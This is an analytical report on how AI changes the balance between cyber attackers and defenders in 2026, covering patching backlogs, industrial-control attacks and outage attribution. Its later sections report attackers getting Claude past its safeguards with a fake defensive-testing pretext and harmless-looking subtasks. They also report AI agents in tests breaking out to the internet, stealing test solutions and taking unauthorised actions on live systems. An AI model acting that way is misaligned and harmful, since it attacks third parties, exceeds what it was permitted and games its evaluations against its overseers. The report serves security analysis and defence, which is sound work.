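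In September, OpenAI limited the most advanced security functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will match that model between January and April 2027. This estimate could easily be too early or too late, because nobody has measured how long open-weight developers take to repeat a jump of that size.

### Whether models can already plan industrial attacks

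The delay matters most for equipment that takes years to replace. In October 2026, the cybersecurity vendor Frenos published tests of how well ten models could attack such equipment. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of them produced successful attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts.

Frenos gave each model information about a target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and a goal. The model had to put the steps in an order that would reach the goal, and the researchers checked the plan in a simulation. The 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

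| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Press accounts differ on which models did well. Sabin calls only the three weaker models frontier, but Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* counts all six as frontier, which fits the other figures better. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't work out how many months the open-weight ones trail, or whether some scored badly because they refused to help.

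At a 36% success rate, five independent attempts would include at least one working plan 89% of the time (1 − 0.638⁵). Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a piece of equipment may misunderstand it every time. An attacker also can't tell a good plan from a bad one without a simulator or a real target. However, Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service.

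Frenos acknowledged important limits to its tests, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and the tests did not show AI choosing or attacking targets without human direction. But Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used fairly simple software to guide the models, and that better software could have improved the results.

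Booz Allen, a consultancy that also sells security services, built a replica factory network in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. It told frontier AI models only which ranges of network addresses to look at. The models achieved all eight of its attack goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Another model took over the operators' screens.

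The replica was isolated, and a person had to give approval before the models could take any physical action. Some simple protections also worked for a while. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands. An operator can change default passwords and restrict remote commands without replacing the controllers, and those steps could take weeks rather than years.

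### How long preparation takes

AI shortens the time defenders have to install security patches. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and without help it built working exploits for the flaws that eight of them fixed. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, it built eight exploits that gave a low-level user account complete control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also do some of this work when the company switched off their safeguards.

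Users can be exposed even before they have a patch to install. Firefox's developers publish fixes as source code before the finished update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 access to fixes that were public but not yet shipped. It turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Even users who install every update within the hour are exposed during this gap. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten it by shipping updates sooner after publishing the fixes.

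In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action. Uren reports that they warned AI was narrowing the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. OpenAI and more than 100 organisations issued their own warning in August.

Defenders are slow by comparison. Only about a third of UK businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and by the end of 2024, owners of American infrastructure had not fixed most of the problems that CISA reported early that year.

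Industrial controllers take even longer to upgrade. Operators commonly keep them for ten years or more, because they are expensive, they still work, and replacing one means stopping whatever it controls. Sabin adds that many operators are short of staff and money, and that even testing or upgrading a system can disrupt the service. A utility that relies on its normal replacement cycle to get more secure controllers could wait most of a decade.

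### How much exposure the delay leaves

An organisation is exposed from the time attackers can readily get a capability until it has prepared for that capability:

exposure = preparation time − buffer, or zero if the result is negative

If the buffer is six months, near the upper end of the estimates, a company that needs one month to prepare is never exposed. A hospital that needs nine months is exposed for three months, and a utility that needs 60 months because it has to replace its controllers is exposed for 54. A longer buffer would reduce the exposure of the hospital and the utility but make no difference to the company.

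| Preparation time | No buffer (stolen model) | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 months | 60 | 56 | 54 | 48 |

The disagreement over whether open-weight models trail by four months or seven matters mainly to organisations like the hospital. If governments and AI companies doubled the buffer from six months to twelve, they would remove the hospital's exposure entirely but shorten the utility's by only a ninth. The utility would gain far more from preparing faster. If it could put its old controllers behind a well-guarded connection in five months, which would stop most of the same attacks, it would be ready before a six-month buffer ran out.

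The formula assumes that preparation starts as soon as the buffer does. If the hospital notices the danger only after four months, its nine months of work end in month 13, and its exposure rises from three months to seven. Many organisations start preparing only after an attack, so the buffer doesn't help them. Exposure measures how long an organisation is vulnerable to a capability, not how much harm it suffers, since an attacker may never target it. Capabilities also rarely arrive all at once, so the exposed period usually has no exact start or end.

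### Repeated jumps and the backlog

Frontier models keep improving while organisations prepare their defences. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved the Zero Energy network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve. This makes preparation harder than it would be with a single buffer followed by a single period of catching up, which many organisations could manage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend in the spring, AISI could not say whether the jump was a single break or the start of a faster trend.

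Suppose a new capability appears at the frontier every six months and becomes widely available six months later. Suppose also that a hospital needs nine months of work to prepare for each one, and that its small staff can prepare for only one at a time.

| Capability | Appears | Widely available | Hospital ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 |
| Second | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
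| Third | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 |
| Fourth | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 |

Each exposure lasts three months longer than the one before, because the work takes three months longer than the interval between capabilities. From month 12 onwards, the hospital is always exposed to at least one capability that attackers can easily get. Extending the buffer from six months to nine would shorten every exposure by three months, but each would still be three months longer than the last. If the hospital could do the work in six months, it would be ready for each capability just as it became widely available.

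This example probably overstates the problem for measures that protect against many kinds of attack. A hospital that has separated its networks, tested its backups and changed its default passwords does not have to repeat all this work when a better model comes out. The backlog is more realistic for work that each new model creates, especially patching the flaws it finds.

By late October 2026, that work was already straining the specialists who respond to cyber incidents, the Wall Street Journal reported. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that security people were calling "Black October", including flaws in GitLab, a platform programmers use to store and share code. He took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs, though he expected the number of new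 flaws to take a long time to level off. A hospital without its own specialists would be competing for the same people.

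## Whether defenders can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them

The hospital in the last example falls behind because each new model finds more flaws for it to patch. In the long run, more searching could leave fewer flaws to patch, because a program has only so many. But that requires repairs to keep up with discoveries, and in 2026 they have mostly lagged far behind.

### Why more searching helps attackers first

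Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, compare defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as valuable. Their model of software flaws follows the same pattern, so when both sides search more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

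A simplified version of the model shows the effect in numbers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. Attackers find 100 × p flaws on average. Defenders miss each of those with a chance of 1 − p, which leaves:

flaws attackers can use = 100 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p. If p is 0.1, attackers find 10 flaws on average, and defenders have already fixed one of them, so 9 remain usable. If better tools raise p to 0.5, attackers find 50, of which 25 remain usable. At 0.9, attackers find 90, but defenders have fixed 81 of those, so only 9 remain usable.

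The model helps to explain an older disagreement. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, so finding and fixing flaws did little to hinder them. His argument holds at the low end of the scale, where defenders' work removes only one of the attackers' ten flaws, but not at the high end, where it removes nine.

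This assumes defenders fix every flaw they find before an attacker can use it. If they patch only 60% in time, the formula becomes 100 × p × (1 − 0.6p), and defenders lose their late advantage.

| Share of found flaws that defenders patch in time | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 28 | 17 |
| 60% | 9 | 35 | 41 |
| 30% | 10 | 43 | 66 |

Suppose attackers and defenders each have an independent chance p of finding a given flaw, and defenders patch a share s of the flaws they find in time. The number of flaws attackers can use then rises with p until p reaches 1/(2s). If s is 0.5 or less, 1/(2s) is at least 1, so better searching by both sides always gives attackers more usable flaws.

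Attackers and defenders may not be equally good at finding flaws, as Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. If an obscure program has 100 flaws, and attackers find 90 while its maker independently finds 10, attackers will still have about 81 left after the maker patches everything it found.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The calculation treats the two searches as independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimised tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favour defenders. There are signs of such overlap in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Its developers have seen several cases in which AI tools identified a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently, according to the 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They now plan to release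 fixes more often instead of saving them up.

Overlap helps much less when patching is slow. If both sides find the same flaws and defenders patch 60% of them in time, attackers are left with 4, 20 and 36 flaws at the three levels of skill, compared with 9, 35 and 41 when the searches are independent. The improvement is small at the highest level because the remaining flaws are all ones that defenders know about but haven't fixed. Overlap also makes it more dangerous to leave a known flaw unpatched, since somebody else has probably found it too.

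The model also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, while programmers keep adding new ones. If defenders removed 60% of a program's flaws each year and new code added 30 new ones, the number would settle at 50, where removals equal additions (0.6 × 50 = 30). If AI tools doubled the amount of new code without making it any safer, the number would settle at 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated discovery would decisively favour defence only if defenders found a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

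Lohn expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of the code defenders have to protect. He also warns that organisations may use AI to set up their defences because it is cheap or fast, even if it does the job badly. But AI could also help clean up a vast amount of old code.

The experience of curl, an open-source tool that much other software uses to transfer data, gives some support to both expectations. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 reports of possible flaws that his project received in November 2026 from a scanning service run by Anthropic. Some came with suggested patches that were almost exactly right, but one report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg's team noticed the error, but a small project that accepted AI-written patches without careful review might not have.

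Rewriting a program with AI also doesn't get rid of most of its flaws. One group spent a reported $8,600 on AI agents that converted curl from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Stenberg counts 81 security flaws that his project confirmed in 2026, and thinks Rust would probably have prevented 14 of them. He has worked on curl for thirty years and dislikes rewrites on principle, but his count of flaws doesn't depend on that. During the roughly three weeks that the conversion took, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still has.

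Flaws also differ in how much they matter to attackers. CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of real attacks using 1,363 of them. An organisation that could pick out those 1.4% in advance would have far less patching to do. But a flaw usually joins the list of exploited flaws after someone has used it, so the list mostly helps organisations that attackers reach later.

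### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best controlled evidence on finding and fixing flaws together comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with ARPA-H. For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The competing teams' automated systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and each successful task cost about $152.

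DARPA's written results give higher rates (86% found and 68% patched) than the raw counts, which come to 77% and 61%. Both higher rates fit a total of 63 flaws, so DARPA may have excluded seven. By either measure, the teams patched about four in five of the flaws they found. They also improved quickly from the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%.

If attackers had tools as good as the finalists' and every patch took effect at once, these rates would leave attackers about 30 of every 100 flaws, close to the worst case of 31 at that patching rate. Defenders would be just past the point where extra searching starts to help them.

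The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in programs written in Java and six in C, the language of most operating systems. The teams produced 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C ones. Patching may therefore be harder in the kind of code on which other software depends, though the numbers are small. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* adds that the maintainers of one C program had found and fixed one of the flaws in parallel. The organisers passed the real flaws to the projects concerned. Their results count the patches that teams wrote, whether or not projects accepted them or users installed them.

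### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing tested the whole process on software that people use. The results depended greatly on who owned the code. By May 2026, six weeks after the project began, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies using an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, maintainers had patched only 75.

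Part of the reason was that projects normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. By November most of the early reports had passed that limit, but little had changed overall. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source scans.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
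| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Not every report went through all the stages, because 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had fixed 12% of what Anthropic reported. That figure somewhat understates how well they are keeping up, because Anthropic sent about half of the reports after early September and some of the unreviewed ones will be mistaken. It may also overstate how well users are protected, because Anthropic warns that a released fix won't necessarily be widely installed. Nobody has published how many of the 629 fixes reached users.

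Outside critics doubt some of the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic had released too few details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them.

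By November, Garrity could trace only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company counted 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger covers only 7,349 findings, and Anthropic withholds the details of each until its disclosure period ends, so timing may explain part of the gap. On either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the possible flaws.

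Many of the 37,966 candidates may not need fixing. The curl project confirmed only 11% of the reports it received as security flaws. At that rate, about 4,200 of the candidates would be real, still nearly seven times the number fixed. The true number is probably higher, because curl is unusually well tested and the project recently raised its bar for what counts as a flaw.

### The load on maintainers

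Most open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have to read each report, decide whether it is right, write or check a patch, and make sure the patch breaks nothing else. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told the company they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Curl's 45 reports arrived in one automated email. Stenberg submitted them to the project one at a time over several days to spare his team. Five were security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and the last was the one that had the problem backwards. Stenberg found the reports mostly accurate, but thought they were far too long and labelled far too many bugs as security flaws. When he wrote, his team had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs, and he was wondering whether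 to stay in the programme.

Curl is one of the better-placed projects, with a founder who works on it full time, but it has still had to change its routine. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project had brought its October release forward by several weeks because of one serious flaw, and that the release would also fix 21 lesser ones. A project with a single part-time maintainer would have found this much harder.

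Anthropic said publicly in October that it was limited by how many findings people could validate. It has eased that limit partly by launching a scanner that lets maintainers request results and sort through them themselves. Maintainers who volunteer get the findings sooner, but they also take over the checking that paid security firms used to do.

OpenAI's work on Linux shows how fast the number of findings can grow. In a ten-day run in October, an unreleased model searched the kernel, the core of the operating system, and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. They cost about $1,279 each, according to the 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Other contributors patched just over 100 kernel flaws of that type in the same ten days. OpenAI has begun sending patches with its reports, starting with the most critical, but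 kernel developers still have to review them.

Large companies cope better. Writing patches isn't what holds back repairs at Microsoft, which has released more than 5,100 security fixes this year. It released nearly 1,100 in November alone, according to Hackaday, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025.

### Between a published fix and an installed one

A fix for open-source software often passes through several organisations before it protects anyone, and attackers can study it at each stage. Anthropic's and Ament's experiments showed that models can turn published fixes into working exploits. A flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code shows how much time an attacker might get to build such an exploit.

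A flaw in the Linux kernel could let an outsider take control of some servers without a password. Kernel developers published a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable and were preparing updates. For about two weeks the fix was public while many administrators had no update to install, though those who knew about the problem could switch off the affected feature. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through that feature, and saw scanning that appeared to be looking for the flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation by 6 November, perhaps because the flaw is hard to trigger.

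Faster releases, which OpenSSH now plans, shorten the wait for fixes but give customers more updates to handle. Bundling fixes, as Microsoft does each month, reduces the number of installations but puts more changes into each one. If each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something at a company that uses all the affected products, the chance that something breaks would be about 1% in a month with 100 fixes and about 10% in a month with 1,100. The company would have to choose between testing for longer, which leaves attackers more time, and accepting more breakdowns.

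### Whether hurried patches caused the November outages

Several large American organisations had serious computer failures in mid-November 2026. *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* (Singh) summarises a Financial Times report that officials and security experts suspected the failures were caused by a rush to fix flaws found by AI. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, denied that a cyberattack was responsible and blamed the pressure to patch many flaws at once. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected the same cause at the National Security Agency.

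The organisations' own disclosures support the claim in one of the four cases. The details come from Singh and from Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

| Organisation | What failed | Cause given | Public link to an AI-found flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services, for about a day | An earlier network capacity upgrade | Microsoft denies any |
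| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the country | Excess data from routers in Texas and Arkansas, with no underlying cause announced | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Banking services | A software bug in its own hardware | None |
| NSA | An internal communications network | Scheduled maintenance | Yes |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA had been patching a flaw announced in October, which researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. He also told a House committee there was so far no indication that the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

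The Financial Times seems to have been right about what officials believed, but for most of the outages the officials' explanation is still a guess. The administration also has a reason to favour that explanation. Mother Jones reports that officials presented the disruption as a sign that America was leading the effort to harden its infrastructure, at a time when the country's main cyber security agency has lost more than 1,000 employees.

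Rushed patches are a real danger, whatever caused the other three failures. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told reporters that organisations now put emergency patches into core systems within hours, often without full testing. A source at a major bank told The Business Times that the bank was rushing through a wave of recent patches. Lohn urged AI developers in 2025 to reward reliability over novelty. Neuberger still thinks AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, though she now works for a venture capital firm. If an agency with the NSA's expertise can disrupt its own network with a patch, a water utility has good reason to test patches before installing them.

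### The slowest step

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone has found it, confirmed it, and written, tested and installed a patch. The share of flaws that defenders patch in time is the product of their success rates at each step after the first. If they succeed 90% of the time at each of those four steps, they patch 66% of flaws in time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the 60% row in the table is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

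Defence is now limited by how fast flaws are repaired, not by how many are found. If attackers and defenders each have a 90% chance of finding any given flaw, and defenders patch 60% of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, attackers are left with 41 usable flaws out of every 100. Raising both sides' chance of finding a flaw to 100% would reduce that only to 40, while raising the share patched in time to 90% would reduce it to 17. A software maker or government would do more good by spending on faster repairs than on more searches.

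The slowest step in fixing a flaw depends on the software. For open-source projects, it is confirming reports and reviewing patches, because few people know the code well enough to do that work. AI can already draft many of the patches. For software from a large company, the slowest step comes after release, when customers have to test and install the update. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, made this point in September 2025, according to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*.

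Across society, installing patches is probably the step that slows defenders most. Faster work at earlier steps protects systems only once the patches are installed, and AI has sped up installation least. This limit has little effect on browsers and cloud services, which their makers update, and the greatest effect on industrial controllers.

Lohn suggests making more software provably secure so that there are fewer flaws to patch, but only a few small programs and pieces of hardware meet that standard today. Anthropic's more immediate advice to organisations that can't keep up is to shorten testing and installation times where they can, and to adopt protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as hardened default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs.

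## What attacks in 2025 and 2026 show

So far, few attacks in 2025 and 2026 have both used AI for much of the work and interrupted services that people rely on. Where investigators have shown that AI played a large part, the attackers stole information or failed to reach industrial equipment. The public evidence doesn't establish that attackers used AI in the attacks that disrupted water, power or food.

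| Case | Part played by AI | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate | Intrusions at a few of about 30 targets |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Most of the technical work | Breach of the office network, with no sign that the attacker reached the pumps |
| American water systems, July 2026 | Not established | Lockouts, manual operation, boil-water notices |
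| British power plant, summer 2026 | Not established | Reported four-day shutdown |
| European supermarkets, 2026 | Not established | Spoiled food and fires |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote the attackers' scripts | None reported |

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected two months earlier. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model run programs and carry out long tasks, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state.

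The attackers chose the targets and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, much the same pretext the hacker in Addis Ababa used. Claude then explored networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, and people had to check its claims.

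All of this comes from Anthropic's account of its own product. Some security researchers complained that the company hadn't published the technical traces others would need to check the account or look for the same intruders. The Mexican case makes the central claim easier to believe, because outside investigators examined the attack files and found a similar division of labour.

Anthropic could also see the attackers' requests on its own servers, so it closed their accounts and warned the victims. Nobody would have seen those requests if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

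### The attempt on a Mexican water utility

In late February 2026 the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of files from an operation against several Mexican government organisations. An unknown attacker had stolen vast amounts of government data and civilian records since December. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting operational technology, to study that intrusion, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives the results.

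Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. After the attacker got into the utility's office network in January, Claude planned the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept improving it as attempts failed. Dragos thinks this cut days or weeks of work to hours.

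The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the industrial systems. Without being prompted, it identified the server as a valuable target that might lead to critical infrastructure. It then tried a long list of likely passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

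A single password on the server's login page stopped the intruder, presumably because it was neither the factory default nor easy to guess. This suggests that cheap defences can still work, but also that many more attackers will now try, because a model helped an intruder with no knowledge of industrial equipment find the way towards it within hours.

Dragos concluded that current models make industrial systems more visible to intruders but don't give intruders new ways to manipulate them. It hadn't seen any real attacker use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would gain from alarm about AI, which makes these findings somewhat more credible.

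### The intrusions into American water systems in July 2026

American agencies had been warning about attacks on industrial controllers for months before July. On 7 April the FBI and six other agencies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March, a group linked to Iran had been connecting to controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet. It had disrupted equipment at government, water and energy organisations, and a few victims had lost money or had to interrupt operations. The agencies thought the campaign had escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

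The group changed the programs on the controllers and the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to staff. The agencies' technical account doesn't mention AI. It also traces the group's use of some internet addresses back to January 2025, before any model could complete expert-level security tasks. The group's activity therefore began without much help from frontier models.

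On 22 July the agencies updated the advisory and extended it to more manufacturers. WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share warnings, sent it to its members the same day. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026) strongly recommended taking the controllers off the open internet.

Five days later, a wave of intrusions began. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, according to MeriTalk's *CISA urges water utilities to disconnect exposed systems*. More than 30 of the affected water systems were in Minnesota. By 5 August the number of states had reached at least 12, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

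CISA later published the first federal count. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes it as "over 100 internet-exposed systems" targeted in the water sector during July, commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. Some of the attempts may have failed, and one utility may own several of the systems. Even 100 separate victims would be about 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States.

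The intruders changed passwords and network addresses, and some utilities had to switch to manual operation or tell customers to boil their water, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that the hackers affected water pressure in some towns and that the boil-water notices were precautionary. Utilities issue these notices when pressure drops because dirty water can seep into the pipes. Staff quickly isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Being able to run plants by hand seems to have limited the damage.

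Officials have leaned towards blaming Iran but have not done so definitively. At the end of July investigators had not publicly named anyone, according to a summary of NBC's reporting by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS on 18 August, called the attacks Iranian and "months in the making". In mid-November, NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, still described the link to Iran as suspected.

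None of these accounts contains evidence that the July intruders used AI. They may have used it, but they had little need of it. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, well before models could do such work, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices. The two counts measure different things, but a group could go from 75 devices in one campaign to 100 targeted systems in one month through practice alone.

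### The advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA issued a separate warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). In this case the agencies do say that the attackers, whom they don't name, were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers looked for controllers that were reachable from the internet and had old software or weak protection. Many had default passwords or almost no login protection.

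The agencies described this activity as reconnaissance and capability development. The attackers were testing their methods on particular controller models and reading data to understand the sites they might later disrupt. The agencies list possible consequences, such as damaged equipment and injured staff, but report no disruption so far. Headlines such as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) therefore suggest somewhat more than the agencies claimed.

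The August advisory is evidence that somebody is using AI to prepare attacks on industrial equipment, but it does not show that AI caused the lockouts in Minnesota. A connection to the July intrusions is plausible because Sabin noted that the kind of device in the advisory had played a key role in the attacks on water systems, and the July update had already added Siemens controllers to the Iranian group's targets. However, the agencies did not name the attackers in August or mention the July intrusions, and SC Media also described the actors as unspecified.

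The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools of this kind. That supports Murphy and Stone's argument that a shortage of skilled labour had protected weak organisations. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that an attacker once might have had to buy a controller or read through its manuals. The agencies did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or how much longer the work would have taken without it.

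### A British power plant and European supermarkets

In August the Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The paper said the attack did not affect Britain's wider power supply. Sabin, who relays the report, says the shutdown happened at about the time the American water attacks began.

The evidence for the details is thin. CERT-EU, the cyber security service for the European Union's institutions, lists a disruptive attack on a "small-scale power generator in the UK". This supports the basic story, though CERT-EU may have relied on the same press coverage. Mueller said in August that nobody outside knew what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached. He had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Sabin's account includes no evidence that the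 attackers used AI against the plant.

According to NDTV, hackers remotely heated hundreds of refrigerators in European grocery stores overnight, some to 49°C, which spoiled food and started fires. Several of the stores were in small towns and rural areas, where experts think security is weaker. American and French officials believe Iranian hackers could be responsible. Iran's ambassador to France denied this and suggested another country might be to blame. American officials were also investigating whether Iran was involved in attacks on the networks of two energy tankers bound for Texas in September.

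These attacks fit the pattern Murphy and Stone predicted, in which attackers target small organisations that seldom drew attention before. They don't confirm Murphy and Stone's explanation, that AI makes attacks cheaper, because a government at war can also reach such targets by assigning more people.

### AI systems that attacked during tests

AI agents have also broken into real organisations without a human attacker directing them. According to CERT-EU, the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's network in July combined several flaws, including a previously unknown one, to reach the internet and steal the solutions to their test. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' live systems.

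Another CERT-EU bulletin records that a Meta model later connected to the internet and compromised another organisation's systems. It also records 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

These incidents are the best evidence that the abilities AISI measured in simulations carry over to real networks. They are weaker evidence about crime, because the companies that ran the tests had the strongest models, a great deal of computing power and no fear of arrest. They are still a reason to read Dragos' conclusion narrowly. Dragos had seen no attacker use autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems, but this covers only what attackers had chosen or managed to do, and AI companies' own agents have since gone further against ordinary computer networks.

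### What economy-wide counts show

Counts of ordinary cybercrime show no clear surge in successful attacks, though the best data end too early to cover the strongest models. In the UK government's survey, the share of businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the previous year was 50% in the 2024 edition and 43% in both the 2025 edition and the newest. The last interviews took place in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most of the incidents are phishing messages, so the total could stay stable even if more serious attacks increased.

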